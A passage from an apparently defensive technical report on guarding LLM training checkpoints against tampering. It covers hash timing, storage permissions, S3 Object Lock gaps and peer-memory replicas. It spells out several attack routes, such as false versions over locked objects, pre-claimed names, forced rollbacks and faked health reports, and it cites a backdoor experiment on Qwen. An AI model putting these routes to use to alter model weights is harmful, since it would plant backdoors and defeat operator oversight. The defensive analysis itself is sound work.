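A digest can reveal only changes made after the hash function read the data. If the upload software computes the digest two minutes after staging, it will hash any changes an intruder made to the buffer in that time, and those changes will pass every later check against the digest. Object stores can compare an upload with a checksum from the client, but this shows only that the data arrived as the client sent it.

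The following timeline compares possible hashing points for one 2.8 GB shard. It assumes that:

- staging takes 1 second, slightly longer than Wright and colleagues measured;
- hashing runs at 1 GB per second, so a separate pass takes 2.8 seconds (actual speeds depend on the algorithm and the processor);
- a local drive accepts 0.7 GB per second from each rank, so writing a local file takes 4 seconds;
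- 2,048 ranks share the 40.1 GB per second that Lablup measured, so writing to shared storage takes about 140 seconds;
- the reports and the commit take 5 seconds, and reading the shard back takes as long as writing it.

The table gives the time from the start of staging until the hash function has read the last byte. During that time, an attacker can change any bytes the hash function has not yet read, and the digest will match the altered data.

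| Hashing point | With a local file | Writing directly to shared storage |
|---|---|---|
| Staging buffer, in a separate pass | 3.8 s | 3.8 s |
| Byte stream during serialization | 5 s | 141 s |
| Local file, before the upload | 7.8 s | no local file |
| Byte stream during the upload | 145 s | 141 s |
| Stored shard, read back after the commit | 290 s | 286 s |

Writing directly to shared storage changes the second row most. Without a local file, the software serializes the data only as fast as shared storage accepts it, so a digest computed on that stream takes more than two minutes to finish. Computing the digest in a separate pass over the buffer avoids the delay.

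With a save every 30 minutes, hashing the buffer leaves newly saved data exposed for 0.2% of the run, while hashing during the upload leaves it exposed for about 8%. At DeepSeek's five-minute interval, hashing during the upload leaves it exposed for nearly half the run. These percentages cover only the time before hashing. Afterwards, the digest helps only if the attacker cannot replace it, which depends on where the operator stores the digest or who holds the signing key.

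Shortening the interval to 3.8 seconds wouldn't stop a program already running on the machine. The parameters changed in the Qwen backdoor experiment would take up about 66 MB, and at an assumed 10 GB per second a program could overwrite that much in under 10 milliseconds. Early hashing helps mainly by reducing the number of people and programs that could make an undetected change. An attacker who can reach only the local file, the upload software or the storage service could change the checkpoint undetected if the digest is computed from a read-back after the commit, but not if it is computed from the staging buffer.

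Computing the digest in GPU memory would also protect the copy in host memory. The computation would have to finish before the next optimizer update for the digest to match the copy. The digest still wouldn't detect changes that code inside the training process had made earlier.

Hashing the buffer has a drawback at resume. The stored file's digest differs from the buffer's because the file holds the tensor values in serialized form, with extra information about their types and layout. A job that has only the buffer's digest must therefore decode the file before it can check the values, and decoding an untrusted pickle file can run an attacker's code.

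Jeon's test software keeps one digest of each tensor's type, shape and values and another of the complete file, and a large run could do the same. The file digest would allow a check before decoding, and the tensor digest would detect changes made between the buffer and the file. A run could also serialize the whole shard in memory and hash it there, which needs roughly another 2.8 GB per rank but produces an early digest of the exact file. PyTorch 2.7 also has an experimental hook that lets developers process each item's bytes as PyTorch writes them. Developers could compute digests in this hook, although on a direct write the digests would finish only as fast as storage accepts the data.

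### What crash and corruption tests establish

Jeon's study of November 2025 tested how checkpoints written in three different ways survive crashes and accidental damage on a Mac. The first, unsafe mode writes a file without forcing it onto the disk. The second writes a temporary file, forces it onto the disk and then renames it, which is also how PyTorch writes its metadata file. The third does the same and also forces the directory entry onto the disk, so that the new name survives a crash.

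| Write mode | Median time | 99th-percentile time | Added time at the median | Added time at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.47 ms | 3.02 ms | none | none |
| File forced to disk | 3.87 ms | 6.30 ms | 56.5% | 108.4% |
| File and directory forced to disk | 4.55 ms | 20.27 ms | 84.2% | 570.6% |

These figures measure the overhead of safer writing, and the study doesn't report the overhead of its SHA-256 checks separately. The test files held only 128 KB of model data and 64 KB of optimizer state, so fixed overhead probably accounts for much of the difference. The percentages are a poor guide to the overhead for a 2.8 GB shard.

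Jeon then stopped the program during 430 saves in the unsafe mode, and none of them left a usable checkpoint. In 400 trials, the program stopped after writing the model file. In the other 30, it stopped later, with 10 trials each before the manifest, partway through it and before the commit file. The commit file was still missing at all four points, so the new checkpoint would have been incomplete in any write mode. The trials show that the validity check rejects unfinished saves, but they do not measure how much protection the two safer modes add, because Jeon ran no crash trials in those modes.

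The corruption tests used checkpoints that the software had finished writing. Jeon damaged 400 by flipping bits, 400 by overwriting a stretch with zeros and 400 by cutting files short. The software detected 99.9% of the cases, missing only one overwritten file. It detected the shortened files because they failed to load, and the rest by their file digests. Jeon does not explain the miss. The most likely reason is that the overwritten stretch was already all zeros, since any change to the bytes would almost certainly have changed the SHA-256 digest.

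This detection rate does not apply to deliberate tampering, because every trial left the stored digests unchanged, and an attacker with access to the same directory could replace them too. All the damage also came after hashing, so the tests do not cover earlier changes in a staging buffer. The tests ran on a single computer, so they also do not cover the other ranks, storage services and administrators of a training cluster.

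The software's response to damage could help an attacker. When a checkpoint fails its checks, the software tries the next older one, and Jeon argues that this is safe without human confirmation because the checks raise no false alarms. That is reasonable for disk errors, but an attacker who can damage files could corrupt the newest few checkpoints and choose how far back the run goes, without forging anything. An operator who expects deliberate interference could let the job fall back automatically after one failed check, but require a person to approve the resume if several recent checkpoints fail together.

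## Permissions and write-once rules in file systems and object stores

A checkpoint shard spends a few minutes in a staging buffer but often stays for weeks in shared storage, where anyone with write access may be able to change it. Write-once rules can stop even authorized accounts from changing or deleting stored data for a set period. Many of these rules protect the stored bytes but not the name that programs use to find them, so a run can load a false checkpoint while the real one is still intact in storage.

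### Write access on a parallel file system

Three groups can normally change a checkpoint on a parallel file system: programs running as the job's user, anyone with root access (full administrative control) on a machine that mounts the file system, and the administrators of the storage servers.

Making a shard read-only after the save does little against a program running as the job's user, because that user owns the file and can make it writable again. Permission to delete or rename a file comes from its directory, so any account that can write to the checkpoint directory can usually replace a read-only shard with another file.

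Root access on one training machine is often enough to act as any user of the file system, because many clusters trust each machine to report correctly which user made a request. Operators can configure the storage servers to treat a remote root user as an unprivileged account (root squashing), but an intruder with root access can switch to the job's account before sending the request. Cryptographic authentication makes this harder, but the job's credentials are still on the machine. With eight GPUs per machine, a job on 16,384 GPUs runs on 2,048 machines, and an intruder on any one of them might be able to change every checkpoint in the shared directory.

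Some Linux file systems have an immutable attribute that blocks all changes to a file until root clears it, which stops the job's user but not root. Read-only snapshots are usually stronger. A snapshot preserves the directory tree as it was at one moment, and the training machines can read it, but only a storage administrator can delete it. Snapshots take up little space at first but use more as the job deletes old checkpoints, because they keep the deleted data.

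### Permissions in two managed checkpoint services

In an object store, every request comes from an identity, such as a person, machine or piece of software. Policies determine which requests each identity may make, and a role is a named set of permissions. Only people who control an identity with write permission or who can edit the policies could tamper with a checkpoint.

Google Cloud's multi-tier checkpointing service keeps recent checkpoints in the memory of the training machines and backs some of them up to a bucket. Its setup guide, *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing*, tells customers to give the service the Storage Object User role on that bucket. According to the guide, the service only writes backups and never modifies or deletes them. The role allows much more, as this comparison based on Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage*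 shows.

| Action | Object User | Object Creator | Object Viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new object | yes | yes | no |
| Read and list objects | yes | no | yes |
| Delete an object | yes | no | no |
| Replace an existing object | yes | no | no |

Replacing an object requires permission both to create and to delete objects, according to Google Cloud's *IAM permissions for Cloud Storage*. A role without the delete permission would therefore prevent someone who steals the service's credentials from replacing or deleting existing backups.

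The ready-made Object Creator role is too narrow, because the service needs permission to list the bucket's contents to mount it and to read backups to restore them. A custom role with permission to create, read and list would be the closest fit, but it might not work. The service reaches the bucket through Cloud Storage FUSE, which presents a bucket as a directory of files. According to Google Cloud's documentation, when someone copies a file into such a directory, FUSE first creates an empty object and then uploads the finished file under the same name. The upload replaces the empty object, which requires delete permission. Google's sample configuration turns on streaming writes, which upload data as a program writes it (*Google Cloud's Cloud Storage FUSE CLI reference*). This may avoid the replacement, but an operator would have to test it before relying on it.

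The role belongs to the checkpoint service, not the training program, so a flaw in the training code does not automatically give an attacker access to the bucket. However, the service runs on every training machine, and an intruder with root access could probably use the service's credentials.

AWS's equivalent for its HyperPod training clusters gives the training program more direct access. The AWS guide *Set up managed tiered checkpointing* lists S3 write permission for the training pod (the container or group of containers that runs the training code) as a prerequisite. Any code in that pod, including a compromised library, can then write to the bucket. The risk is greater because the service uses pickle to decode what it reads back.

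In S3, the same permission, `s3:PutObject`, covers both creating and replacing objects. In a bucket that keeps no old versions, an upload under an existing name overwrites the data. To allow creation but not replacement, an operator has to add conditions to the bucket's policy.

Even a perfect create-only permission wouldn't stop an attacker from adding a checkpoint. HyperPod's loader uses the checkpoint from the latest available step unless the training code specifies one. An attacker who could only create objects might upload a complete false checkpoint with a higher step number than the genuine one, and an unattended restart would probably load it. Preventing this requires a trustworthy record of which checkpoint to load.

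### Why encryption at rest does not help

Object stores usually encrypt data before writing it to disk and decrypt it for any identity with permission to read it. They encrypt a false shard with the correct key too, and later decrypt it for the resuming job without an error.

Encrypting the shards on the training machines before the upload gives more protection. If the encryption method includes an authentication tag, someone with access only to the storage can't make a new shard that decrypts correctly, but they could still put back an older encrypted shard. As with message authentication codes, any machine that holds the key could forge valid shards.

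### How S3 Object Lock works

Object Lock is the write-once feature of S3. It requires versioning, which keeps each upload under a name as a separate version with its own identifier. S3 returns the newest version, called the current version, when a request gives only the name. A lock applies to a single version and prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting it. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two kinds of protection, retention periods and legal holds, and one version can have both.

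A retention period lasts until a retain-until date. The uploading program can set this date, or the bucket can have a default period in days or years, which S3 counts from the time of upload. Retention has two modes, which differ in who can end the period early.

In governance mode, an identity can delete the locked version or shorten its retention if it has the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission and includes a special header in the request. The S3 web console adds this header automatically, so the header does little to prevent mistakes. Governance mode can keep a training job from deleting its own checkpoints, but it can't stop an administrator who has the permission or can grant it.

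In compliance mode, no user, not even the root user of the AWS account, can delete a locked version, shorten its retention period or change its retention mode. The only way to delete the data early is to delete the whole account, so it makes sense to keep locked checkpoints in a separate account that the training staff cannot close.

A legal hold has no end date. Any identity with the `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` permission can place or remove one, so the protection depends on who has that permission. A legal hold is useful in an investigation, when staff want to preserve a suspect checkpoint but don't know for how long.

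Operators of training runs have a similar difficulty with fixed dates, since a run may take weeks longer than planned. AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026) announced an alternative in September. An event hold protects a version until someone releases the hold, and the version then stays locked for a further period, from one day to 100 years, that the operator chose in advance. An operator could hold every checkpoint until the run ends and set the further period to 30 days. An attacker who gained permission to release holds could start the 30-day countdown but could not delete the checkpoints until it ended.

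AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events* suggests giving one identity permission to release holds and another permission to delete versions. In compliance mode, neither can remove a checkpoint alone, and even together they must wait for the retention period to end. In governance mode, a single identity with the bypass permission can remove a checkpoint alone and without waiting.

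An upload with its own lock settings overrides the bucket's default lock, so a misconfigured program could save checkpoints with a lock of one day instead of 30. AWS recommends rejecting such uploads with a bucket policy or, better, with a resource control policy, which neither a bucket policy nor an account administrator can override.

### A false version on top of a locked one

Object Lock prevents changes to a version of an object but still allows new versions under the same name. It also allows delete markers, placeholders that make an object look deleted while its versions remain in the store. An attacker can therefore change what a resuming job receives without altering the genuine shard.

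The following example assumes a bucket with a default 30-day lock in compliance mode and an attacker with stolen credentials that allow uploading and deleting.

| | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The training job uploads `step-5000/shard-0007` | S3 stores it as version A and locks it |
| 2 | The thief tries to delete version A | S3 returns an "access denied" error, and A remains |
| 3 | The thief uploads a false shard under the same name | S3 accepts it as version B, which becomes current |
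| 4 | The restarted job reads the shard by name | S3 returns B, the false shard |
| 5 | The thief deletes the name without giving a version | S3 reports success and adds a delete marker |
| 6 | The restarted job reads the shard by name | S3 returns a "not found" error |
| 7 | The restarted job asks for version A | S3 returns the genuine shard |

Object Lock works as documented and keeps version A safe throughout, but a job that stopped at request 4 would train from false data. At request 6, the job might fall back to an older checkpoint. With its default setting, Megatron-LM could even restart from random weights if it found no checkpoint.

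The default lock also applies to version B unless the thief chose other settings for it. If it applies, the thief can't remove the false shard before the lock ends, and investigators can compare it with the original to see exactly what changed.

The solution is to pin version identifiers. S3 returns an identifier for every upload to a versioned bucket. The saving software can collect these in a list, and the resuming job can request exactly the versions on the list. For 2,048 ranks, a checkpoint in ByteCheckpoint's layout has 6,144 files and one map, so its list would need 6,145 identifiers. The list itself needs protection, such as a signature, because anyone who can edit it can direct the job to other versions.

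Pinning usually requires changes to the loading code. PyTorch's metadata file records each shard's path but not its version, so the loader has to look up the shard's version identifier before opening it. The loader also has to read the metadata file by version, since a false metadata file could direct the ranks to other shards. An operator can enforce this with permissions, because S3 has one permission for reading the current version and another for reading a version by its identifier. If the resuming job has only the second, a read by name alone fails instead of returning a false shard.

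### Rejecting uploads under an existing name

If changing the loader is impractical, an operator can stop the training job from uploading under a name that is already in use. In S3, a client can do this with a conditional write, which is an upload with the header `If-None-Match: *`. S3 stores the object only if none exists under that name. Otherwise, the upload fails with error 412.

An attacker could leave out the conditional-write header, so the bucket has to require it. AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* gives a sample policy that rejects uploads without the header. The policy has to exempt the individual parts of a large upload, because S3 checks the condition only when the client completes the upload. The checkpoint software also has to send the header, or its saves will fail.

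Under this policy, request 3 in the example would fail because version A is current. The thief could get around the rule by making request 5 first, because S3 checks only the current version. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* specifies that the upload succeeds if that version is a delete marker. OVHcloud's *Object Storage* documents the same behaviour for the French provider's S3-compatible service, which treats a marked object as absent. On both services, requiring the header protects existing names only if the job's identity also lacks permission to delete.

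Most training jobs delete old checkpoints to save space, so if they lose permission to delete, something else has to do the cleanup. A lifecycle rule, under which the store deletes objects after a certain age, can do this without any identity having permission to delete. In S3, a lifecycle rule cannot delete a version that is still locked. Permission to edit the rule should stay outside the training cluster, because a changed rule could place delete markers on checkpoints or remove them as soon as their locks expire.

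Conditional writes have another weakness when names are predictable, because S3 gives a name to the first upload that finishes and does not reserve it for one in progress. In the earlier timing example, a 2.8 GB shard took about 140 seconds to reach shared storage. A thief could finish uploading a false shard under the same name in that time, or upload one hours earlier under the name of a future step. The genuine upload would then fail with error 412.

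The checkpoint software should treat that error as a possible attack. Many programs retry an upload after a network failure, and "already exists" then often means only that the first attempt succeeded. But if the software moves on without checking, the false shard becomes part of the checkpoint. It should first compare the existing object with the data it was trying to upload. Including a long random part in each name would also make it much harder to occupy a name in advance.

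AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether copies into such a bucket work. The page on enforcement lists conditional copy requests as not implemented, but the general page on conditional writes gives an example of one. Operators who move checkpoints between buckets should test a copy before a run depends on it.

### Locks in other storage services

Google Cloud offers retention policies for whole buckets and retention settings for individual objects. In a bucket without versioning, the lock protects an object's name as well as its data. According to Google Cloud, an attempt to delete or replace the object before its retention period ends fails with an error, so a job that reads by name gets the original. In a bucket with versioning, another upload can make the locked version noncurrent, and a job that reads by name then gets the new upload, as on S3. Google Cloud describes the same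 exception for locks on individual objects. A team that turns on versioning as an extra precaution could therefore weaken the protection of its checkpoint names.

Anyone with the right permission can shorten or remove a retention policy on a Google storage bucket until someone locks it. Locking is irreversible. Afterwards, nobody can shorten the retention period, and the bucket can't be deleted until every object in it has reached the required age. Google also prevents customers from making a checkpoint in a locked bucket unreadable by destroying its encryption key before its retention ends.

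Microsoft's Azure has two forms of the feature. The stricter one, described in *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*, applies to a container, Azure's term for a bucket. It allows new objects but rejects every attempt to overwrite an existing one, even after the retention period has ended. The other form applies to individual object versions. An overwrite then creates a new version, according to *Version-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*, so readers have to pin version identifiers, as on S3. In both forms, administrators can shorten or remove the policy until someone locks it, which Microsoft recommends doing within about 24 hours.

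Many of these locks do not work with file access to the same data, a serious limitation because much training software is built to work with files. The table compares the services, including a VAST Data storage system that companies can run in their own data centres. VAST Data's *S3 Object Locking Overview* describes a locking feature that closely follows Amazon's.

| Service | Upload under the name of a locked object | Limits on file access |
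|---|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock | creates a new current version | none stated in the Object Lock guide |
| Google Cloud, without versioning | fails | FUSE can read the bucket but not write to it |
| Google Cloud, with versioning | creates a new current version | as above, and FUSE does not formally support versioning |
| Azure, container level | fails | no access over NFS 3.0 or SFTP |
| Azure, version level | creates a new current version | as above, and no hierarchical directories |
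| VAST Data | creates a new current version | no access to the same bucket over NFS or SMB |

(NFS, SMB and SFTP are common protocols for reaching files over a network.)

The restriction on FUSE affects Google's own checkpoint service, which uses FUSE to reach its backup bucket. Customers apparently can't protect that bucket with a retention policy, because the service's writes would fail.

Write-once rules can also interfere with how software commits a checkpoint. Orbax can save into a temporary directory and rename it at the end, but Azure doesn't allow anyone to rename or move a protected object in a container with hierarchical directories. Megatron-LM updates a pointer file with every save, and a lock on that file's name would block the update. NVIDIA's in-progress marker has to be deleted when the save is complete. If a lock prevented that, a resuming job would skip a good checkpoint.

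A second bucket avoids most of these conflicts. The training job saves to ordinary storage, and after the commit, a separate program copies the checkpoint to a locked bucket. Only this program can write to the locked bucket, and it runs outside the training cluster under its own identity. An intruder on a training machine can then change the first copy but not the second.

This leaves a gap between the save and the copy, in which an attacker could change the shards before the program reads them. Copying the 5.67 TB example at the speed of the original write takes at least 2 minutes 20 seconds. The copying program can detect changes made during the gap if it has digests from the staging buffers that it has reason to trust. On AWS, S3 can instead replicate new objects to a bucket in another account. With the faster replication option, AWS guarantees that 99.99% of objects arrive within 15 minutes.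 Replication would copy a false version too, but the genuine version would remain locked in both buckets.

### What it costs to keep locked checkpoints

The locks add little to the bill. AWS charges only the ordinary request price for event holds, and Microsoft has no extra capacity charge for protected data. The main expense is storing checkpoints that the operator would otherwise have deleted.

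Saving the 5.67 TB example checkpoint every hour and keeping each copy for 30 days takes 720 copies, or about 4.1 petabytes. Prices vary by provider, region and contract, so the table below assumes $0.02 per gigabyte per month, roughly what large cloud providers have charged for standard object storage in recent years. The third schedule follows the sample settings in Google's checkpointing guide, which also keep one copy per month and one per year indefinitely. The last column shows the time between neighbouring copies that are about ten days old.

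| Schedule | Copies | Data | Monthly cost | Gap at ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour for 30 days | 720 | 4.08 PB | $81,600 | 1 hour |
| Every hour for 7 days, then daily up to 30 days | 191 | 1.08 PB | $21,700 | 1 day |
| 24 hourly, 7 daily and 5 weekly copies | up to 36 | 0.20 PB | $4,100 | 1 week |
| Daily for 30 days | 30 | 0.17 PB | $3,400 | 1 day |

Since July 2026, S3 customers have been able to reduce these costs by moving data on the day they create it to storage classes that cost up to 40% less, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 removes 30-day minimum for transitions to S3 Standard-IA* (2026). At the full discount, the first schedule would cost about $49,000 a month.

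Even the most expensive schedule is cheap compared with the training. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 16,384 GPUs cost about $32,800 an hour, so a month of hourly copies costs as much as two and a half hours of training. But locking every checkpoint at DeepSeek's five-minute interval would mean 8,640 copies, 49 petabytes and about $980,000 a month. A run that saves that often would do better to lock one checkpoint an hour and leave the rest in ordinary storage.

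The gap between copies matters when staff discover tampering late. Suppose they learn that someone altered a checkpoint ten days earlier. With weekly copies, the last good copy is on average three and a half days older than the tampering. Repeating those days takes about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or $2.8 million at the assumed price, in addition to the ten days of training lost since the tampering. With daily copies, the average extra loss is half a day, or about $390,000.

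Daily copies for 30 days are therefore better value for this purpose than Google's sample schedule, which was presumably meant for ordinary backups. Hourly copies for the first week cost another $18,300 a month, which is worthwhile if the operator thinks there is more than about a 5% chance each month of having to undo tampering from the past week. All of this assumes staff notice the tampering within 30 days. If it might go unnoticed for longer, keeping one copy a week until the end of the run costs only about $113 per copy per month.

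In compliance mode, an operator can extend a lock but never shorten it, so the practical way to thin out old copies is to lock every copy for a short time and later extend the locks on those worth keeping. Extending the locks on a checkpoint of 6,145 objects takes 6,145 requests. Google's bucket-wide policy gives all objects the same period, so different periods require separate buckets or locks on individual objects.

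Permission to extend locks can also be misused. If someone extended the locks on all 720 copies to ten years in compliance mode, the operator would owe about $9.8 million for storage over those ten years and could avoid the charges only by closing the account. S3 lets bucket owners set a maximum retention period in the bucket policy, and they should do so before giving any automated program permission to extend locks.

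## Copies held in the memory of other machines

Write-once rules don't cover a checkpoint in host memory, because memory has no retention dates and each new checkpoint normally overwrites an old one. The integrity of a peer replica therefore depends on the security of the machine that holds it.

### Why training systems keep peer replicas

Checkpoints were originally copied to other machines' memory because remote storage was slow. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Gemini* that a checkpoint of MT-NLG, a very large language model, takes 42 minutes to reach remote storage at 20 gigabits per second. Even if each save starts as soon as the last one ends, a failure wastes 105 minutes on average: 42 minutes of training done while the newest complete checkpoint was being saved, an average of 21 minutes of training after that save, and 42 minutes to read the checkpoint back.

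GPU machines usually have spare host memory. An AWS machine with eight A100 GPUs, for example, has 320 GB of GPU memory and 1,152 GB of host memory. The network between such machines is also much faster than their connection to storage. Gemini keeps checkpoints of large models in this spare memory and can save one at every training step. Wang and colleagues believe it was the first system to use spare memory this way, and they report that it recovers from failures more than 13 times faster than earlier systems.

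Google took a similar approach with its unrelated Gemini models. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes restoring training from redundant copies of the model state held in memory. Goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, rose from 85% to 97% for the largest job.

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports recovery times for a system that keeps checkpoints in local memory, the memory of an adjacent machine and remote storage. The tests used two 20-billion-parameter models trained on 16 GPUs in four machines.

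| Failure | Source of the checkpoint | Time to load it | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software crash | local memory | 4.5–5.5 s | 8.8–9.6 s |
| Loss of one machine | peer memory | 9.6–9.8 s | 18.0–18.4 s |
| Loss of the whole rack | remote storage | 18.4–19.8 s | 23.9–25.7 s |

Full recovery includes redoing the lost training steps. On this small cluster, doing without the peer replica would have added less than eight seconds per failure. The replica saves more time in a large run, where thousands of ranks share the storage system. Reading the 5.67 TB example checkpoint takes about 140 seconds from shared storage and perhaps ten from peers. At Llama 3's rate of nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day, reading from peers would save about 17 minutes a day, or 1.2% of the run.

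Frequent saving matters more than fast loading. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, those interruptions would cause the loss of almost two hours of training a day, and a replica made at every step would preserve most of that training. Developers therefore have good reason to keep peer replicas and protect them.

### Four designs

NVIDIA's resiliency library divides the ranks into groups and copies each rank's shard to every other rank in its group. According to NVIDIA's *Usage guide*, the copies go into a local checkpoint directory. An operator can put this directory on a drive or on a RAM disk, which is memory that programs use like a drive. If a restarted machine lacks its own shards, the library fetches them from other group members.

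AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing* describes a service that stores checkpoints through a memory daemon, a background program that manages memory across the cluster. The service copies each checkpoint to adjacent machines and periodically saves one to S3. It opens one TCP port and eight UDP ports on every machine for this traffic. AWS restricts access to these ports by default and recommends keeping the restrictions.

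Google's multi-tier service runs a program called the Replicator on every training machine. The training job saves to a RAM disk, and the Replicator copies the data to peers and to Cloud Storage. When the job starts, it writes a control file, `replicator.yaml`, to the same RAM disk. This file specifies which peers receive copies and how often to make backups. The Replicator then creates a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) for each GPU or TPU worker, and each worker restores its state from its own link.

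In HyperPod's checkpointless recovery, healthy ranks that are training an identical copy of the model send their current weights and optimizer state to a failed machine's replacement, so the job doesn't need stored replicas. According to AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training*, the job must have at least two copies of the optimizer state. If the failure interrupts an update, the healthy ranks finish it before they send anything. If this kind of recovery isn't possible, the job loads a checkpoint from storage.

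The table compares how the four designs protect the data, according to their guides.

| Design | Who can write the copy | How the receiver authenticates the sender | Checks on restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA local checkpointing | any program with write access to the directory | no method documented beyond group membership | the copy has the requested identifier |
| HyperPod tiered checkpointing | the memory daemon, acting on requests it accepts | no method documented, only network restrictions | none documented for copies in memory |
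| Google's Replicator | the training job and the Replicator | no method documented | none documented |
| HyperPod checkpointless recovery | the training process on the healthy rank | no method documented, although HyperPod assigns the ranks | healthy ranks agree on the step, enough of them remain, and checksums pass if enabled |

In every design, an administrator of the machine that holds the copy can change it. The services may have protections that aren't described in their guides, but an operator would need to confirm this with the provider. Network restrictions block outside access to HyperPod's ports, but a compromised training machine is already inside the restricted network.

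A program that can write to Google's RAM disk might change the control file before the Replicator reads it, so that copies go to a machine an attacker controls or backups happen less often. It might also redirect a restore link to an older or altered checkpoint before the worker reads it. Google Cloud recommends at least 30 minutes between backups, so the newest checkpoints usually exist only on RAM disks, with no locked copy to compare them against.

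Checksum validation in the checkpointless system is off by default, although one of AWS's sample configurations turns it on. AWS describes it as an integrity check on the model state but doesn't specify the algorithm or the values it compares. An ordinary checksum would not stop a deliberate change. With validation off, altered weights on a healthy rank would pass the documented checks as long as the rank's step number was right. A separate health check confirms only that the GPU responds, not that the weights are genuine.

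### How much one machine can supply

NVIDIA's grouping rule determines whose data each machine holds. For W ranks in groups of F with a jump of J, each group consists of the ranks

n, n + J, n + 2J, …, n + (F − 1)J,

where n = aJF + b, a runs from 0 to W/(JF) − 1, and b runs from 0 to J − 1.

With 16 ranks, groups of two and a jump of eight, W/(JF) is 1, so a can only be 0, while b runs from 0 to 7. The groups are ranks 0 and 8, 1 and 9, and so on up to 7 and 15. If each machine has eight GPUs, ranks 0 to 7 are on machine A and 8 to 15 on machine B. The jump of eight puts the two members of every group on different machines, so losing one machine never destroys both copies of a shard.

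This arrangement protects well against hardware failures, but recovery can depend on the integrity of a single machine. If B fails, A holds the only remaining replicas of ranks 8 to 15 and sends them to the replacement machine. A also supplies its own half of the state, so an intruder on A could alter the entire state from which the 16-rank job resumes.

In a larger job, the same settings pair up the machines, so an intruder on one machine can reach only its partner's replicas. If 2,048 ranks on 256 machines write the checkpoint, two machines hold about 0.8% of it, which is still about 40 times the share of parameters that Fogel and colleagues changed in their Qwen experiment.

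An altered replica usually has no effect unless the partner machine loses its own copy, so an intruder who simply waited for that to happen would probably fail. At the 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day that Salpekar and colleagues report, a given machine would cause one about every 435 days, which gives a chance of about 12% in a 54-day run. Many interruptions also leave the hardware usable. Kim and colleagues cite reports that restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

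An intruder who has altered a replica doesn't have to wait for a machine to fail if they can cause a failure. In Gemini, a program on each machine reports the machine's health to a shared database, and a coordinating program uses these reports to determine when to replace a machine and where the replacement gets its checkpoint. Anyone who could write false health reports might trigger a recovery from a replica they had altered. The reports therefore need the same protection as the checkpoints.

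TierCheck has a different weak point in how its ranks choose the checkpoint to load. After a crash, each rank reports the newest version it can recover, and the job uses the lowest number reported so that every rank returns to the same step. A single compromised rank could therefore report an old version and pull the whole job back to it. TierCheck deletes old copies once a newer checkpoint is safe in remote storage, which limits how far back the job can go. But a false report might then leave the job unable to find a version that every rank can load.

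### When replicas disagree

Two replicas of the same shard should match exactly. If they don't, at least one has changed, but the comparison can't show which. With a third copy, a majority vote can identify the changed one, provided that only one of the three has changed.

NVIDIA's group size includes the rank's own copy, which is lost if its machine fails. A majority vote among the remaining copies therefore needs groups of four. The table assumes 2.8 GB shards and eight ranks per machine. Its last column follows NVIDIA's requirement that the directory have room for two checkpoints per rank, multiplied by the group size.

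| Group size | Copies left after one machine fails | What comparing them can show | Space per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | nothing | 90 GB |
| 3 | 2 | whether a copy has changed, but not which | 134 GB |
| 4 | 3 | which copy has changed, if only one has | 179 GB |

Groups of three also don't suit many jobs, because the number of ranks must be divisible by the group size times the jump. A job with 16,384 ranks, for example, can't be split into groups of three. It could use groups of four, but NVIDIA's documentation doesn't describe any comparison between copies, so an operator would have to add the vote.

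A majority vote among three copies works only if the copies are independent. An attacker with an administrator's account on all the machines could change all three in the same way. The copies would also agree if an attacker altered the shard before the original rank sent it.

A digest stored outside these machines is stronger evidence than a vote among the replicas. If the original rank hashes its shard right after staging and sends the digest to a separate system, a resuming job can check each replica independently. The digest shows which of two differing replicas is genuine, and it prevents two altered copies from outvoting a genuine third. The job needs only one intact copy to recover the shard, and if no copy matches, it can fall back to remote storage.

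The digests take up little space. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so a checkpoint with 2,048 shards needs 64 KiB of digests. Saving a checkpoint at every 20-second step would produce about 283 MB of digests a day, compared with 24.5 petabytes of checkpoint data.

Computing the hashes is harder to fit into a fast recovery. A full checkpoint in TierCheck's 20-billion-parameter test was 228 GiB, or about 15 GB per GPU. At 1 GB per second, hashing one GPU's part would take about 15 seconds, while fetching it from a peer took about 9.7 seconds. Hashing the data in blocks on several processor cores at once would reduce the delay. The 2.8 GB shards in the earlier example would also take less time to hash.

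TierCheck saves full checkpoints only occasionally. In between, it saves compressed gradients and replays them during recovery to rebuild the newest state. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the rebuilt state doesn't match the lost one bit for bit, so a genuine recovery would fail a check against a digest of the lost state. Each rank would instead have to hash the full checkpoint and the gradient files separately.

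Checkpointless recovery can't check a copy against an old digest, because the live state changes at every step, but it may have more copies to choose from. If 16,384 GPUs train eight identical replicas of the model and one rank fails, seven healthy copies of that rank's state remain. The ranks holding them could hash their state at the same step, and a majority would identify the genuine version even if three of the seven had changed. A weight altered in just one replica would produce a different hash, because the replicas all apply the same averaged gradients. This comparison would miss false gradients, which would change every replica in the same way.

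Erasure codes, which some systems use to save memory, do not solve the problem either. A system using these codes stores parity data computed from several pages of memory and can use it to rebuild a lost page. Kim and colleagues use them in Leto to repair pages that the hardware has reported as unreadable, a method that relies on knowing which pages are bad.

A silent change to one page can also corrupt another. Suppose two pages hold the numbers 5 and 3, and the parity is their bitwise exclusive-or, 6. Someone changes the 5 to a 4 without updating the parity, and the page with the 3 then fails. The system would rebuild that page from 6 and 4, get 2 instead of 3, and report no error.

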